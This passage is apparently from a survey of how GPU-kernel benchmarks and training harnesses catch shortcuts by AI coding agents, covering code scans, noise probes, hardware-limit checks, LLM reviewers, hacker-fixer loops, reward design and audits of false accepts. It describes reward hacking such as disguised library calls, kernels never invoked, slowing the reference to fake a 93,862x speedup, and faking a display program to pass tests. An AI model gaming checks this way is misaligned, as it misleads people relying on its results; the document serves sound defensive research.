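Projects differ in which libraries they forbid. The instructions printed in *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ban PyTorch operators but allow the kernel-writing agent to use cuBLAS for matrix multiplication and require it to use cuDNN for convolutions. Cheng and colleagues train their model to write every kernel from scratch, so a convolution that calls cuDNN would break their rules.

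### Scanning the code

The check that takes the least compute is to search the candidate's code for banned calls before running it. Zang and colleagues convert the code into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and search the tree. Their banned list includes direct calls to ATen (PyTorch's built-in library of tensor operations), imports of vLLM, and `ctypes`, a Python module that can load compiled libraries. Without the ban on `ctypes`, a candidate could use it to load cuBLAS directly, as the benchmark does for its own cuBLAS baseline.

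A scan can miss a call that the code doesn't spell out. In Python, `A @ B` multiplies two matrices without naming `torch.matmul`. A program can also assemble a function's name while it runs, for example by joining "mat" and "mul". Zang and colleagues look for some of these tricks, but no list covers them all. In CUDA candidates, the C++ source passed to `load_inline` appears in Python's syntax tree as one long string, so the harness has to search that string separately for library calls.

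Scans also flag code that breaks no rule. A flagged call may be in a branch that never runs, or the task may allow it. Simple text searches are more prone to this error. Li and colleagues searched for signs of low-precision arithmetic and reviewed 19 flagged candidates that had passed their audit. Sixteen only contained code or text for handling number formats, two mentioned a low-precision format only in a comment, and one contained a setting that turned on TF32. Their audit uses the source code to decide what to test, but never fails a candidate because of what the code contains.

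### Blocking functions while the candidate runs

Dai and colleagues disable the functions in `torch.nn.functional` while the candidate runs. This PyTorch module contains ready-made convolutions, activation functions and other common operations. The block takes effect when the candidate makes the call, so disguising the function's name in the source doesn't bypass it.

However, the block covers only that module. It doesn't stop calls to `torch.matmul`, or C++ code that calls PyTorch's operations without going through Python, even though the agent's instructions forbid these calls too. Depending on when the block starts, a candidate may also be able to save a reference to a function before then and use it later. The block also makes no exceptions, so it would stop a candidate from using the module's padding function even on a task that allowed it.

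How well scanning and blocking work depends on how candidates call the library. The table counts candidates that a harness accepted but that failed Li and colleagues' audit, mostly for delegation. All three harnesses used five inputs and a tolerance of 0.01. KernelGYM, from the *Dr. Kernel* project, is the harness without a delegation check.

| Source of candidates | Failed the audit | Accepted with no delegation check | Accepted with blocking | Accepted with a scan |
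|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by Li and colleagues to call cuDNN or cuBLAS | 56 | 56 | 55 | 1 |
| CUDA-L1 | 148 | 136 | 23 | 39 |
| The AI CUDA Engineer | 120 | 97 | 97 | 98 |

The scan caught nearly all the specially built candidates, while the block caught almost none. The block did better on CUDA-L1's kernels. Neither made any difference on the kernels from The AI CUDA Engineer, possibly because those kernels call PyTorch from C++. The scan reconstructs one part of Cheng and colleagues' harness, so the full harness may catch more.

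### Recording what ran and for how long

A profiler records the operations that a program performs, no matter how its source code is written. The simplest check is whether a custom kernel ran at all, and a single trivial kernel is enough to pass it. Zang and colleagues do this by looking for signs of a Triton kernel in the profiler's log, but only on NVIDIA hardware, because the other chips in their study lack an equivalent tool.

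Besides scanning the code, Cheng and colleagues record every PyTorch operation that runs during the candidate's `forward` function. They reject the candidate if it uses a computing operation that isn't on a list of 42 permitted ones, which mostly create, copy or reshape tensors. This also catches library routines that nobody thought to ban.

Such a list can be too strict. Addition isn't on it, so a candidate that uses PyTorch to add a bias after its own matrix multiplication would fail even if the task allowed this. The list contains `empty_like` but not `zeros_like`, so the rule, applied literally, would reject the example kernel in KernelBench's prompt, which uses `zeros_like` to allocate its output. The rule would also miss a candidate whose C++ code calls cuBLAS directly, because that call involves no PyTorch operation.

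Another approach is to measure the share of GPU time spent in the custom kernels. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for each of 30 operations from Alibaba's production systems. Coding agents had to write the kernels in FlyDSL, a language that barely appears in the models' training data.

| Model | Average correctness | Average time in FlyDSL | Operations fully correct | Operations with most time in FlyDSL |
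|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 24 | 26 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 23 | 11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 18 | 6 |

Kimi K2.6 solved 23 operations correctly, but FlyDSL code accounted for most of the GPU time on only 10. Yang and colleagues found candidates that called PyTorch's attention function and others that called ready-made kernels from AITER, AMD's library. Some used Triton instead of FlyDSL. A model that writes its own Triton kernel breaks the language rule but doesn't delegate the work. Both Triton kernels and library calls lower the FlyDSL share, so the share alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

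Time is also an imperfect measure of work, because slow code takes longer to do the same work. Suppose a library multiplies two matrices in 1 millisecond and a badly written custom kernel then takes 3 milliseconds to add a bias. The custom kernel accounts for 75% of the time, although the library did almost all the arithmetic. If the model speeds up its kernel to 0.1 milliseconds, the kernel's share falls to 9% and the candidate looks more suspicious.

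### Replacing a library result with noise

A more direct test changes part of the computation and checks whether the output changes. Zang and colleagues' method, *ghost replay*, runs the candidate normally, then runs it again with its Triton kernel replaced by a function that does nothing. If the output is the same, the kernel contributed nothing and the candidate fails.

Ghost replay runs the candidate again with its kernel removed, and the candidate fails if the output doesn't change. A candidate that uses a library to multiply the matrices and its kernel only to add the bias still passes, because removing the kernel changes the output. A legitimate kernel could also fail if the second run's output occupies memory that still holds the first run's answer. Together, the scan, the profiler check and ghost replay intercepted 13 submissions when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they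 had five.

Li and colleagues reverse the test by leaving the custom kernel in place and corrupting the library's result. Their probe works in four steps:

1. It records the operations that pass through PyTorch's *dispatcher*, the component that chooses the code for each one. It does this for both the reference and the candidate and estimates how much arithmetic each operation involves.
2. It removes the library calls that the task allows and selects the large ones that remain.
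3. It runs the candidate again with the same input and replaces the results of the selected calls with random numbers that have similar statistics.
4. It compares the two outputs. If they differ by more than the threshold, the output depends on forbidden library work and the candidate fails.

For each output element, y is the original value and ỹ is the value after the replacement. The probe calculates

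Δ = max |y − ỹ| / max(|y|, 10⁻¹²)

where the first maximum is over all elements, and the threshold is 0.001. If the candidate calls a library but discards the result, the noise has no effect and Δ is zero. A scan or a timing check could flag the same candidate.

In the second step, the probe selects library calls of the reference's dominant type of operation, such as matrix multiplication, if they amount to at least 5% of the reference's work of that type. It selects other types if they amount to at least 30% of the reference's total work, or at least 30% of the candidate's library work when the candidate's total library work is at least 5% of the reference's total work. In the KernelBench matrix multiplication, a library call that adds a bias to the 65,536 outputs would be far too small to select, compared with 8.6 billion multiplications.

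The probe detected that the CUDA-L1 candidate mentioned earlier fell back on PyTorch's convolution. When the probe replaced the convolution's result with noise, Δ was about 18 million. Such a large value probably means that some of the original outputs were close to zero. This is a weakness of the formula, because even a harmless absolute change in such an output can push Δ above the threshold.

The probe can't test a call it fails to select. Li and colleagues built 60 candidates that delegate their work, and the probe missed eight. Three of these multiplied a matrix by a vector, and the probe estimated their library work at less than 1% of the reference's. The other five used transposed convolutions in a form the estimator didn't recognise. Ordinary output tests caught four of those five because their results were wrong, but the other four of the eight missed candidates passed the whole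 audit.

### Calls that bypass PyTorch

The probe also misses a C++ program that calls cuBLAS directly, because the call never reaches PyTorch's dispatcher. To catch these calls, Li and colleagues record every kernel that the GPU runs and set aside those that PyTorch launched. They then compare the names of the remaining kernels with a list of 23,666 kernel names from cuBLAS and cuDNN.

The check flags a kernel only if its name exactly matches one on the list. In tests, it correctly ignored a hand-written kernel named `ampere_sgemmlike_custom`, which resembles the name of a cuBLAS kernel, and recognised both kernels launched by a direct cuBLAS call. But the list doesn't cover other libraries, and a candidate could contain a kernel that was copied from a library's source code and renamed. A match shows only that a vendor kernel ran, and whether that was allowed depends on the rules of the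 task.

Direct calls were uncommon in this study. Of 313 candidates that failed for delegation, the noise probe alone caught 299, the list of names alone caught 6, and both caught the other 8.

### A comparison on 114 candidates

To compare these checks with time attribution, Li and colleagues had people review a sample of candidates. The reviewers could classify 114 of them, and judged that 34 delegated work without declaring it and 80 were legitimate. The time attribution check used Yang and colleagues' measurement code and flagged a candidate if its own kernels took up at most half of the total running time.

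| | Noise probe and kernel names | Time attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 29 | 33 |
| Violations passed | 2 | 0 |
| Violations with no verdict | 3 | 1 |
| Legitimate candidates flagged | 14 | 48 |
| Legitimate candidates passed | 55 | 27 |
| Legitimate candidates with no verdict | 11 | 5 |

Time attribution missed almost no violations, but only 33 of the 81 candidates it flagged were violations (41%). The probe and the list of names together flagged 43 candidates, of which 29 were violations (67%). If a person reads every flagged candidate, the extra false alarms take up time but do little other harm. In training, each false alarm would penalise a model for following the rules.

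Many of the timing check's false alarms came from short kernels. One softmax kernel ran for 2.84 microseconds of a 7.17-microsecond call, and the check flagged it because its share was only 40%. Neither the reviewers nor the probe found any delegation. In half of the 48 false alarms, the profiler had recorded only one kernel name. The false alarms arose partly because Li and colleagues divided kernel time by the total time of the call, which includes launch overhead. Yang and colleagues describe their measure as a share of GPU time, and under that definition a kernel that ran alone would have a share close to 100%.

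The human labels are uncertain too. Two reviewers judged each candidate independently and agreed about delegation in 80% of cases, and a third person settled the rest. The reviewers accepted library calls that the candidate openly declared, whereas the audit rejected those calls unless the task allowed them. Li and colleagues identified seven cases in which the audit and the reviewers agreed about what the code did but not about whether it was permitted, so some of the 14 false alarms are disagreements about the rules.

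### A kernel that spends 99.6% of its time in cuBLAS

One of the seven cases is a hand-written kernel from robust-kbench, Sakana AI's benchmark. It computes the feed-forward layer of a Llama language model, which consists mainly of matrix multiplications with an activation function between them. The code calls cuBLAS three times for the multiplications and uses its own kernel for the activation function.

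The candidate produced correct output in all 16 of the audit's tests, and all six harnesses in the study accepted it. Its code calls cuBLAS directly, so PyTorch's dispatcher recorded no operations for the noise probe to use. The list of names did identify the three cuBLAS kernels. They ran for 5,435 microseconds, while the custom kernel ran for 21, so vendor code took 99.6% of the GPU time.

Li and colleagues' audit failed the code because they took "handwritten" to mean that the code must do its own core computation. Both human reviewers passed it because it declares its library calls by describing its matrix multiplications as "unchanged GEMMs" (general matrix multiplications).

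Each verdict makes sense for a different purpose. Someone who wants a fast feed-forward layer has no reason to replace cuBLAS, but code that calls cuBLAS doesn't show whether a program can write a matrix multiplication. The code's custom kernel also has little effect on speed, since eliminating its entire running time would make the layer only 0.4% faster.

The audit's account of what ran matches the reviewers', so better detection wouldn't settle the disagreement. The task has to state which operations the candidate must implement, which libraries it may call and for which steps. Dai and colleagues' instructions do this, and would allow the three cuBLAS calls. The permission has to come from the task rather than from a comment in the candidate's code, because a model in training could otherwise learn to write "unchanged GEMMs" above any library call.

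## How are shortcuts caught that no rule describes yet?

Each defence described so far targets a known trick, such as an extra stream or a disguised library call. But many tricks make a kernel appear faster than the chip could possibly run it, and a harness can check for that without knowing how the trick works.

### Comparing the running time with the hardware's limit

A GPU has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data to and from its main memory. It can do both at once, so the slower of the two sets the shortest possible running time:

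minimum time = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on an H100. This takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. The H100 can do at most about 990 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both inputs and writing the output moves about 100 megabytes, which takes at least 0.03 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. If a harness measures less than 0.138 milliseconds, the kernel has skipped work or the measurement is wrong.

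The same calculation exposes the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged. The input has 1.6 billion numbers of four bytes each, so reading them and writing the results would take an H100 at least 3.8 milliseconds. The lab sized its tasks so that PyTorch takes at most 15 milliseconds on that chip. A 374x speedup would therefore mean a running time of at most about 0.04 milliseconds, roughly a hundredth of the 3.8-millisecond minimum. Zhang and colleagues measured the kernel on an H200, but its memory is only about 40% faster, which is too little to explain the gap.

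The check can't catch a shortcut that stays within the limit. If PyTorch took 0.2 milliseconds for the matrix multiplication, any speedup up to 1.45 would pass, even if the kernel skipped the work. A candidate that called cuBLAS would also pass. False speedups are even harder to spot when the reference is inefficient. On the GELU task, where PyTorch runs seven separate kernels, a legitimate kernel was 8.5 times as fast, so a false speedup of 5 would not stand out. The lab calls its limit very conservative because the limit assumes perfect use of the matrix units and no launch overhead. The lab therefore advises a closer look at any kernel that even comes near it.

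The operation count also has to be based on what the task requires, not on how the reference does it. The kernels that multiply by a diagonal matrix skip nearly all of the reference's arithmetic and are still correct, so a limit based on the reference's operations could make their speed look impossible.

### Asking language models to read the code

A reviewer who reads the code can find shortcuts in kernels that produce correct outputs on the test inputs and run at plausible speeds. Zhang and colleagues had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, review 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and were faster than PyTorch with TF32 on. Each model received the reference, the kernel's code and its measured speed and memory use, and classified the kernel as legitimate or not.

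| Flagged by | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 |
| Neither | 405 |

Zhang and colleagues checked the six by hand and counted four as real shortcuts. The other two only had loops written for the task's exact dimensions, which the benchmark allows. One of the four was Kimi K2.6's kernel that applied labels to rows instead of columns, which gives wrong answers on many ordinary inputs.

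Another of the four is less clear. The task is to multiply the numbers in each row of a large matrix one after another and record every intermediate product. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so within about 150 steps the product becomes too small for fp32 and rounds to exactly zero. GPT-5.5's kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops working on a row once its product reaches zero, for a speedup of 4.3.

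Claude Sonnet 4.6 incorrectly flagged the kernel as failing on inputs of 1 or more. The kernel stops only when the product is exactly zero, and zero times any finite number is still zero. The GPT-5.5 review was correct that the result differs only if a NaN or an infinity appears later in the row. The speedup depends on the test data, but the kernel seems correct for all finite inputs.

Requiring both reviewers to agree removed many minor complaints. Most of GPT-5.5's 34 separate flags concerned NaNs and other edge cases. But only Claude flagged another eight kernels. Zhang and colleagues say these used incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions and produced results that happened to fall within the tolerance. If so, the agreement rule let eight faulty kernels through. The 405 kernels that neither model flagged could include more faulty ones.

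Zhang and colleagues then removed the test inputs and the task's dimensions from the prompt and had the models write new kernels, and none of the four shortcuts remained. Four kernels are a small sample, though, and a second attempt with the original prompt might also have produced different code. Programmers need the dimensions to write the fastest kernels, so a prompt could give the dimensions but not the distribution of the values.

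### How accurate is the reviewer?

Lange and colleagues at Sakana AI measured the accuracy of their language-model reviewers, although they used them to find bugs, not shortcuts. Compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute, so the reviewers first predict which kernels will fail. In each round, the system generates eight kernels, and three reviewers vote on compilation, memory access and numerical correctness. The system then tests the four kernels with the most votes on the GPU. This raised the share of proposed kernels that worked by up to 30%.

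The reviewers were right 82% of the time on compilation, 80% on memory access and 73% on numerical correctness. Guessing would give 50%, because half of the kernels in each set were faulty. Each set had only 30 kernels, so the true accuracy behind the 73% could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 86%. Lange and colleagues also used these sets to tune the reviewers' prompts, which may have raised the scores. However, they report similar performance on about 20 new kernels.

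Such accuracy is useful for choosing what to test first, since a faulty kernel still has to pass the real tests. It isn't enough for finding rare shortcuts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 kernels contain a shortcut, and a reviewer correctly classifies 80% of the kernels with shortcuts and 80% of the honest ones. The reviewer would flag 8 kernels with shortcuts and 198 honest kernels, so only 4% of its flags would be correct.

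Measuring a reviewer's error rate requires examples with known answers. METR's *MALT* (2025) contains 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks, labelled for behaviour such as reward hacking. METR has released 7,179 of these records. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* has 1,000 labelled records, but only 154 are clean. Even a reviewer that flagged none of those 154 could have a false-alarm rate of about 2%. On the 1,000 kernels in the example, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms, twice the number of real shortcuts. Neither collection consists mainly of GPU kernels, so a reviewer's accuracy on kernels could differ.

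A reviewer's errors also affect published estimates of how common shortcuts are, because those estimates count the solutions the reviewer flags. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports results from GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up existing software. Its detector classified 30% of solutions as hacks, and 18% of all attempts were flagged as hacks but passed the correctness tests.

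### Publishing the whole run

*KernelBench-Hard* (Arledge, 2026) combines a hardware limit with a review of each run. Coding agents write kernels for an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, and each kernel is scored by the share of the chip's peak speed it reaches. Unlike a speedup over PyTorch, this score doesn't rise when the reference is slow, and a score above 1 is physically impossible. The first version had seven tasks, and Arledge released 84 transcripts of what the agents did. These can show behaviour that the finished kernel doesn't, such as an attempt to edit the tests.

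Arledge also published two known weaknesses in the tasks. One task requires a softmax with Kahan summation, which tracks the rounding error in each addition and corrects for it. Agents that leave out the correction get about twice the speed and still pass, because the error becomes serious only for extreme inputs that the test doesn't include. Another task requires a matrix multiplication in an 8-bit format, but agents can convert the numbers to bf16 and still get a high score. A language model that reviews the code catches only some of these cases.

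In a funding request, Arledge says that every result is audited with a language model's help before it enters the current leaderboard, and that these audits have disqualified several high scores. The planned six-month budget is $15,000, including $5,000 for Arledge's time. Most of that time goes into audits, so a person still has to read the runs.

### Looking for exploits before anyone else does

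A benchmark's developers can also attack their own tests. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often such attacks succeed. They gave three leading models 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a command-line terminal, and told them to pass the tests without doing the tasks. They did not show the models the tests, but the models still succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). For example, one task was to set up a virtual display, and an agent replaced the program that reports the display's resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones.

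To repair such tests, Zhong and colleagues run three agents in a loop:

1. The *hacker* has up to three attempts to pass the tests without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, the *fixer* changes the tests to block that exploit.
3. The *solver* attempts the task honestly. If its solution fails, the system discards the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The loop then repeats, so the hacker has to find a different exploit. For KernelBench, the hacker could read the harness's code, and fixers working on different tasks shared their repairs. One hacker obtained a reported speedup of 93,862 by slowing down the reference instead of making the candidate faster. Checking against the hardware limit would not catch this, because the candidate's own running time can be plausible.

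Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a relatively weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then tested the harness against attacks from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Some attacks used exploits from published reports, and others required the models to find their own.

| KernelBench harness | Gemini, known exploits | Gemini, its own attacks | Opus, its own attacks | Honest Gemini kernels that passed | Honest Opus kernels that passed |
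|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 61% | 98% | 90% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After a further repair | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The second row shows why the solver matters. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had replaced the solver with the PyTorch reference, which always passed. Along with the exploits, the fixer had blocked `load_inline`, the function that most CUDA candidates use to compile their kernels. The reference never calls that function, so running it could not expose the mistake. In round 11 the fixer tried a `load_inline` solution of its own, saw it fail and narrowed the block, after which 94% of the honest Gemini kernels passed. Over the next two rounds, the shared repairs reintroduced the broad block. After the loop, Zhong and colleagues had the fixer relax the rules, using examples of honest kernels that had failed.

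The harness may still be exploitable despite the zeros. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12, so a false speedup of 5 would count as a failed attack. They tested the attacks on a single task, although the other Level 1 tasks use the same harness. They also collected the attacks once and ran them against every version, so the attackers couldn't adapt to the new defences. The loop's own hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

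The results were weaker on Terminal Bench, where 77 tasks have much more varied tests. The success rate fell from 39% to 17% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks and from 50% to 39% for known exploits. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though this loop used a language model as the solver. In one task, the new tests rejected a valid solution that added regularization, a common way to prevent overfitting. A single honest attempt after each change can't cover every valid approach.

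### When the score trains the model

If a benchmark's maintainers discover a shortcut, they can delete the result. In reinforcement learning, the shortcut may already have changed the model by then. Many training methods sample several programs for each task and use the *advantage* of each program to decide how strongly to reinforce it:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

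Suppose seven of eight programs fail and get a reward of 0, and one uses a shortcut and gets 1. The average is 0.125, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the shortcut's advantage is 2.65. If the developers cut its reward to 0.1, the average and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the advantage is still 2.65. Lowering the reward therefore doesn't discourage a shortcut when every other program fails, unless the shortcut gets no more than a failed program does.

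*Kevin* describes this effect in early experiments with a small model that rarely wrote a correct kernel. The developers switched to a larger model, QwQ-32B, so that kernels without shortcuts would also earn rewards. On Level 2 tasks, the larger model took a partial shortcut by writing kernels for simple operations such as ReLU and leaving the convolutions in PyTorch. The developers then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

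Other projects also changed their harnesses or rewards. Dai and colleagues trained their model with five defences against shortcuts. The timing fix in *CUDA-L1* removes the false speedup from every program, including ones that nobody has flagged. Cheng and colleagues give a reward of −1 for forbidden PyTorch operations, but this works only if their harness detects the violation. A model can also learn to satisfy a detector without doing the work, as *Dr. Kernel* found with AutoTriton, which wrote kernels that were never called.

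*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* reports more elaborate versions. Some programs ran a custom kernel and ignored its result, which would satisfy a check that a custom kernel ran. Others computed the answer with a library, then ran a kernel that only copied it. Ghost replay could miss these copying programs because removing the kernel changes the output. The noise probe should catch them if the library call goes through PyTorch.

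Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *StitchCUDA*, include a language model's review in the reward. The reviewer scores each kernel from 1 to 5 on four criteria: avoiding shortcuts, engineering quality, how many of the task's operations it covers, and following instructions. The system converts the total into a number q between −0.5 and 0.5. For a correct kernel with speedup s and no major shortcut, the reward is

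R = min((s + 0.3) · (1 + q), 5)

A kernel that is wrong or has a major shortcut scores zero. The cap of 5 limits how much a false speedup can raise the score. A legitimate kernel with a speedup of 2 scores between 1.15 and 3.45, depending on its review.

The review scores alone would be a poor deterrent, so the rule that sets the reward to zero is essential. Without it, a kernel with the lowest score for avoiding shortcuts and the highest on the other three criteria would have q = 0.25 and get a reward of about 2.9, while a kernel that scored 3 on every criterion would get 2.3. The reviewer was Qwen3-32B, the same model that training started from, so the reviewer and the model in training may overlook the same faults.

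In both this scheme and the one from Cheng and colleagues, a detected shortcut gets the same reward as a legitimate kernel that fails its tests. The model therefore has little to lose by trying a shortcut on a hard task. If a legitimate attempt succeeds 1% of the time and a shortcut escapes detection 5% of the time, the shortcut is rewarded five times as often. A larger penalty for shortcuts would reduce this incentive, but each false alarm would then give a legitimate kernel a lower reward than an incorrect one.

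## How often do the checks reach the wrong verdict?

A harness makes a *false accept* when it passes a candidate that breaks the task's rules, and a *false reject* when it fails one that follows them. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) found both errors in version 0.1 of KernelBench with an fp32 tolerance of 0.0001.

KernelBench accepted three faulty softmax kernels. One lacked a step that makes threads wait for each other, one skipped half of the output, and one wrote every value one position too far to the right. Many correct outputs on that task are around 0.0000025, so small that the tolerance hides these errors. KernelBench also rejected a textbook matrix multiplication when Martínez and Sorensen used it to multiply a matrix by a vector. The largest difference from the reference was 53.5. Each output adds up about a million products of numbers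 between 0 and 1 and comes to roughly 262,000, so the error was about 0.02%, twice the allowance. Switching only to a more careful method of addition reduced the difference to about 0.03.

These cases don't show how common wrong verdicts are, but two audits published in 2026 tried to measure that by running large collections of released kernels through stricter checks.

### Twelve tests for 2,638 accepted kernels

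Shah and Shrestha audited Triton kernels from the *Dr. Kernel* project, each written to replace a PyTorch module. They started with 3,134 kernels for operations such as matrix multiplication, softmax and sums, and kept 2,638 after removing those without a recorded speedup, those with no floating-point input to vary, and 281 that failed because of the compiler or the test setup. The project's release doesn't include a record of which kernels were correct, so they took a recorded speedup as a sign that a kernel had passed the project's harness.

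Their twelve tests follow a list of requirements in Veit's *Kernel Contracts* (2026). Two didn't apply to this collection, because one checks gradients and the other needs information from the compiler. These are the results of the other ten:

| What the test checks | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels the test applied to |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity in the input | 868 | 34.2% |
| Varied values, including zeros, 10⁶ and 10⁻⁶ | 608 | 23.6% |
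| Other input shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
| An fp32 running total for fp16 inputs | 352 | 13.8% |
| Rounding error from the order of addition | 351 | 13.7% |
| Accuracy in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Numbers almost too small to store | 238 | 9.3% |
| An input that exposes a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Five runs with the same input | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

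The first test scatters NaNs and infinities through the input. The kernel passes if its output has NaNs and infinities in the same positions as the reference's output, with the same signs. The shape test changes the batch size, length and width of the input. The repeat test requires five outputs that are identical byte for byte.

Shah and Shrestha also looked for kernels that reuse their output memory. One matrix multiplication with a recorded speedup of 4.04 returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call would overwrite the first result.

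Of the 2,638 kernels, 1,639 (62.1%) failed at least one test. 1,043 (39.5% of all kernels) would have failed at any tolerance because they mishandled NaN or infinity, gave different outputs on repeated runs, reused output memory, crashed or didn't run.

Shah and Shrestha then ran KernelBench's standard check, with its original tolerance of 0.01, on the same kernels. It accepted 2,472, of which 1,487 (60%) failed at least one of the twelve tests. Only 14 kernels failed the standard check but passed all twelve tests. A merely stricter test would produce this one-sided pattern, because it rejects everything the looser one rejects and more. Shah and Shrestha mistakenly argue that such a test would have disagreed with KernelBench in both directions.

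Some of the 608 failures on varied values may be false alarms, because harsh inputs can make a correct kernel fail. Du and colleagues rejected correct kernels in an early version of their audit because they had guessed the size of another benchmark's test inputs and guessed far too high. Shah and Shrestha reduce this risk by scaling the tolerance with the numbers involved.

### The NaN objection

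The 39.5% figure depends mainly on the NaN and infinity test. Of the 1,043 kernels in that figure, 868 failed the test, and without that test the count falls to 229 (8.7%). Those 229 include 62 kernels that didn't run, some of them probably because of the software setup. Excluding them too leaves 167 of 2,576 (6.5%). The share with any violation falls less sharply without the NaN and infinity test, from 62.1% to 42.9%.

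One possible objection is that the kernels were never guaranteed to handle NaN or infinity. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) also gives no guarantees for such inputs in `torch.linalg`, its linear algebra module, but most of the operations in the audit, such as sums and softmax, are outside that module.

A kernel can also lose a NaN by accident. In the R version of PyTorch, the maximum function returns NaN if either input is NaN, according to mlverse's *torch maximum*. Triton's equivalent doesn't pass on NaNs by default, so a Triton kernel that computes ReLU as the larger of x and 0 can turn a NaN into a zero.

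Shah and Shrestha reply that each kernel is supposed to be a drop-in replacement for a particular PyTorch module. If the module passes on a NaN and the kernel doesn't, the replacement changes the program's behaviour. This matters in training, where a NaN is often the first sign of a problem. Their code produced NaNs twice during development, once because an exponential overflowed and once because a parameter drifted until the model's state grew out of control. They noticed both faults because their kernels passed the NaNs on.

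This reply is convincing for an engineer who plans to put the kernel into a training run, but 39.5% is still not an estimate of how many accepted kernels give wrong answers on ordinary data. Neither is 8.7%, because it leaves out every kernel whose only fault is a wrong number, which a test can detect only with a tolerance.

### Four defences of the twelve tests

To answer the likely objection that their tests are too strict, Shah and Shrestha ran them on seven of their own kernels as a control. All seven passed, but Shah and Shrestha had used six of them to set the tolerances, so only one tested the tolerances independently. The shape test applied to only one of the seven. Another kernel had originally failed that test because it didn't check that its inputs had matching sizes. They added this check to both the kernel and its reference. The reference then rejected the mismatched input too,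 so the test no longer applied.

They also added errors of known size to correct outputs to find how large an error had to be for an output to fail each test. For the varied-value test, the threshold was 147 times the rounding error of a correct kernel and 1/57 of the error of a faulty one. For the input designed to expose a bad order of addition, the threshold was only just below the error of a faulty kernel.

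These margins are less reassuring for kernels that use TF32, which have larger errors even when they are correct. Martínez and Sorensen tested five generated matrix multiplications that used TF32 because it is Triton's default. These needed tolerances of 0.0007 to 0.0009 to pass, while the threshold for varied values is about 0.00004. TF32 can't explain much of the overall result, though, because leaving out every matrix multiplication only lowers the share with a violation from 62.1% to 61.9%.

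As a third defence, Shah and Shrestha compared their rewrite of KernelBench's standard check with the original. They ran the benchmark's own code on 1,030 of the kernels, and the two versions agreed on 98.5% of them. This shows that they represented KernelBench fairly, but not that the twelve tests are right.

The most direct evidence comes from 31 kernels that KernelBench's check accepted but the twelve tests rejected. Shah and Shrestha examined them by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken. Another 8 had real errors that a looser tolerance would allow, and 7 were outside the scope of the tests. The sample covered every type of failure but wasn't representative of the whole collection, so the 7 cases can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

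Two further experiments show how much the result depends on the kernels and the software. On an older version of PyTorch, 68.6% of a sample of 245 kernels had a violation. Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 CUDA kernels from The AI CUDA Engineer, and all failed, mainly because they supported only fp32. Without the precision tests, 43 (20.2%) failed. Of these, 37 failed on a new shape, which a KernelBench task doesn't require them to support, only one failed the varied-value test, and none failed because of NaN or infinity.

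### Six harnesses and 716 candidates

In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues measured the errors of six harnesses from published projects. They collected 716 candidates, including 241 from CUDA-L1, 229 from The AI CUDA Engineer and 60 that they built to delegate work to a library. Their audit tests outputs on varied inputs, uses the noise probe to look for delegation, and checks the timing. A candidate passes only if the audit has enough evidence and finds no violation. The audit passed 172 candidates, failed 397 and gave no verdict on 147.

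Li and colleagues then compared these verdicts with those of the six harnesses. KernelBench's harness, for example, accepted 453 of the candidates with an audit verdict, and 298 of those (65.8%) had failed the audit. It rejected 17 of the 172 that had passed (9.9%). Only DeepReinforce, which Li and colleagues rebuilt from a published description, guards against false timing. The last two columns of the table cover only the two main collections, CUDA-L1 and The AI CUDA Engineer. They give the false-accept rate first by the audit's verdicts and then by human reviewers' judgments.

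| Harness | False accepts | False rejects | Main collections, by audit | Main collections, by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | 56.4% | 8.7% | 56.1% | 44.2% |
| KernelBench | 65.8% | 9.9% | 69.8% | 49.7% |
| KernelGYM | 66.9% | 5.2% | 70.8% | 51.6% |
| robust-kbench | 63.7% | 12.2% | 69.7% | 46.1% |
| DeepReinforce | 62.6% | 6.4% | 64.8% | 50.6% |
| MusaCoder | 51.7% | 8.1% | 59.3% | 50.6% |

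The harness with the strictest tolerance, robust-kbench at 0.00001, had the most false rejects. KernelGYM, with a tolerance of 0.01 and no check for delegation, had the fewest false rejects and the most false accepts.

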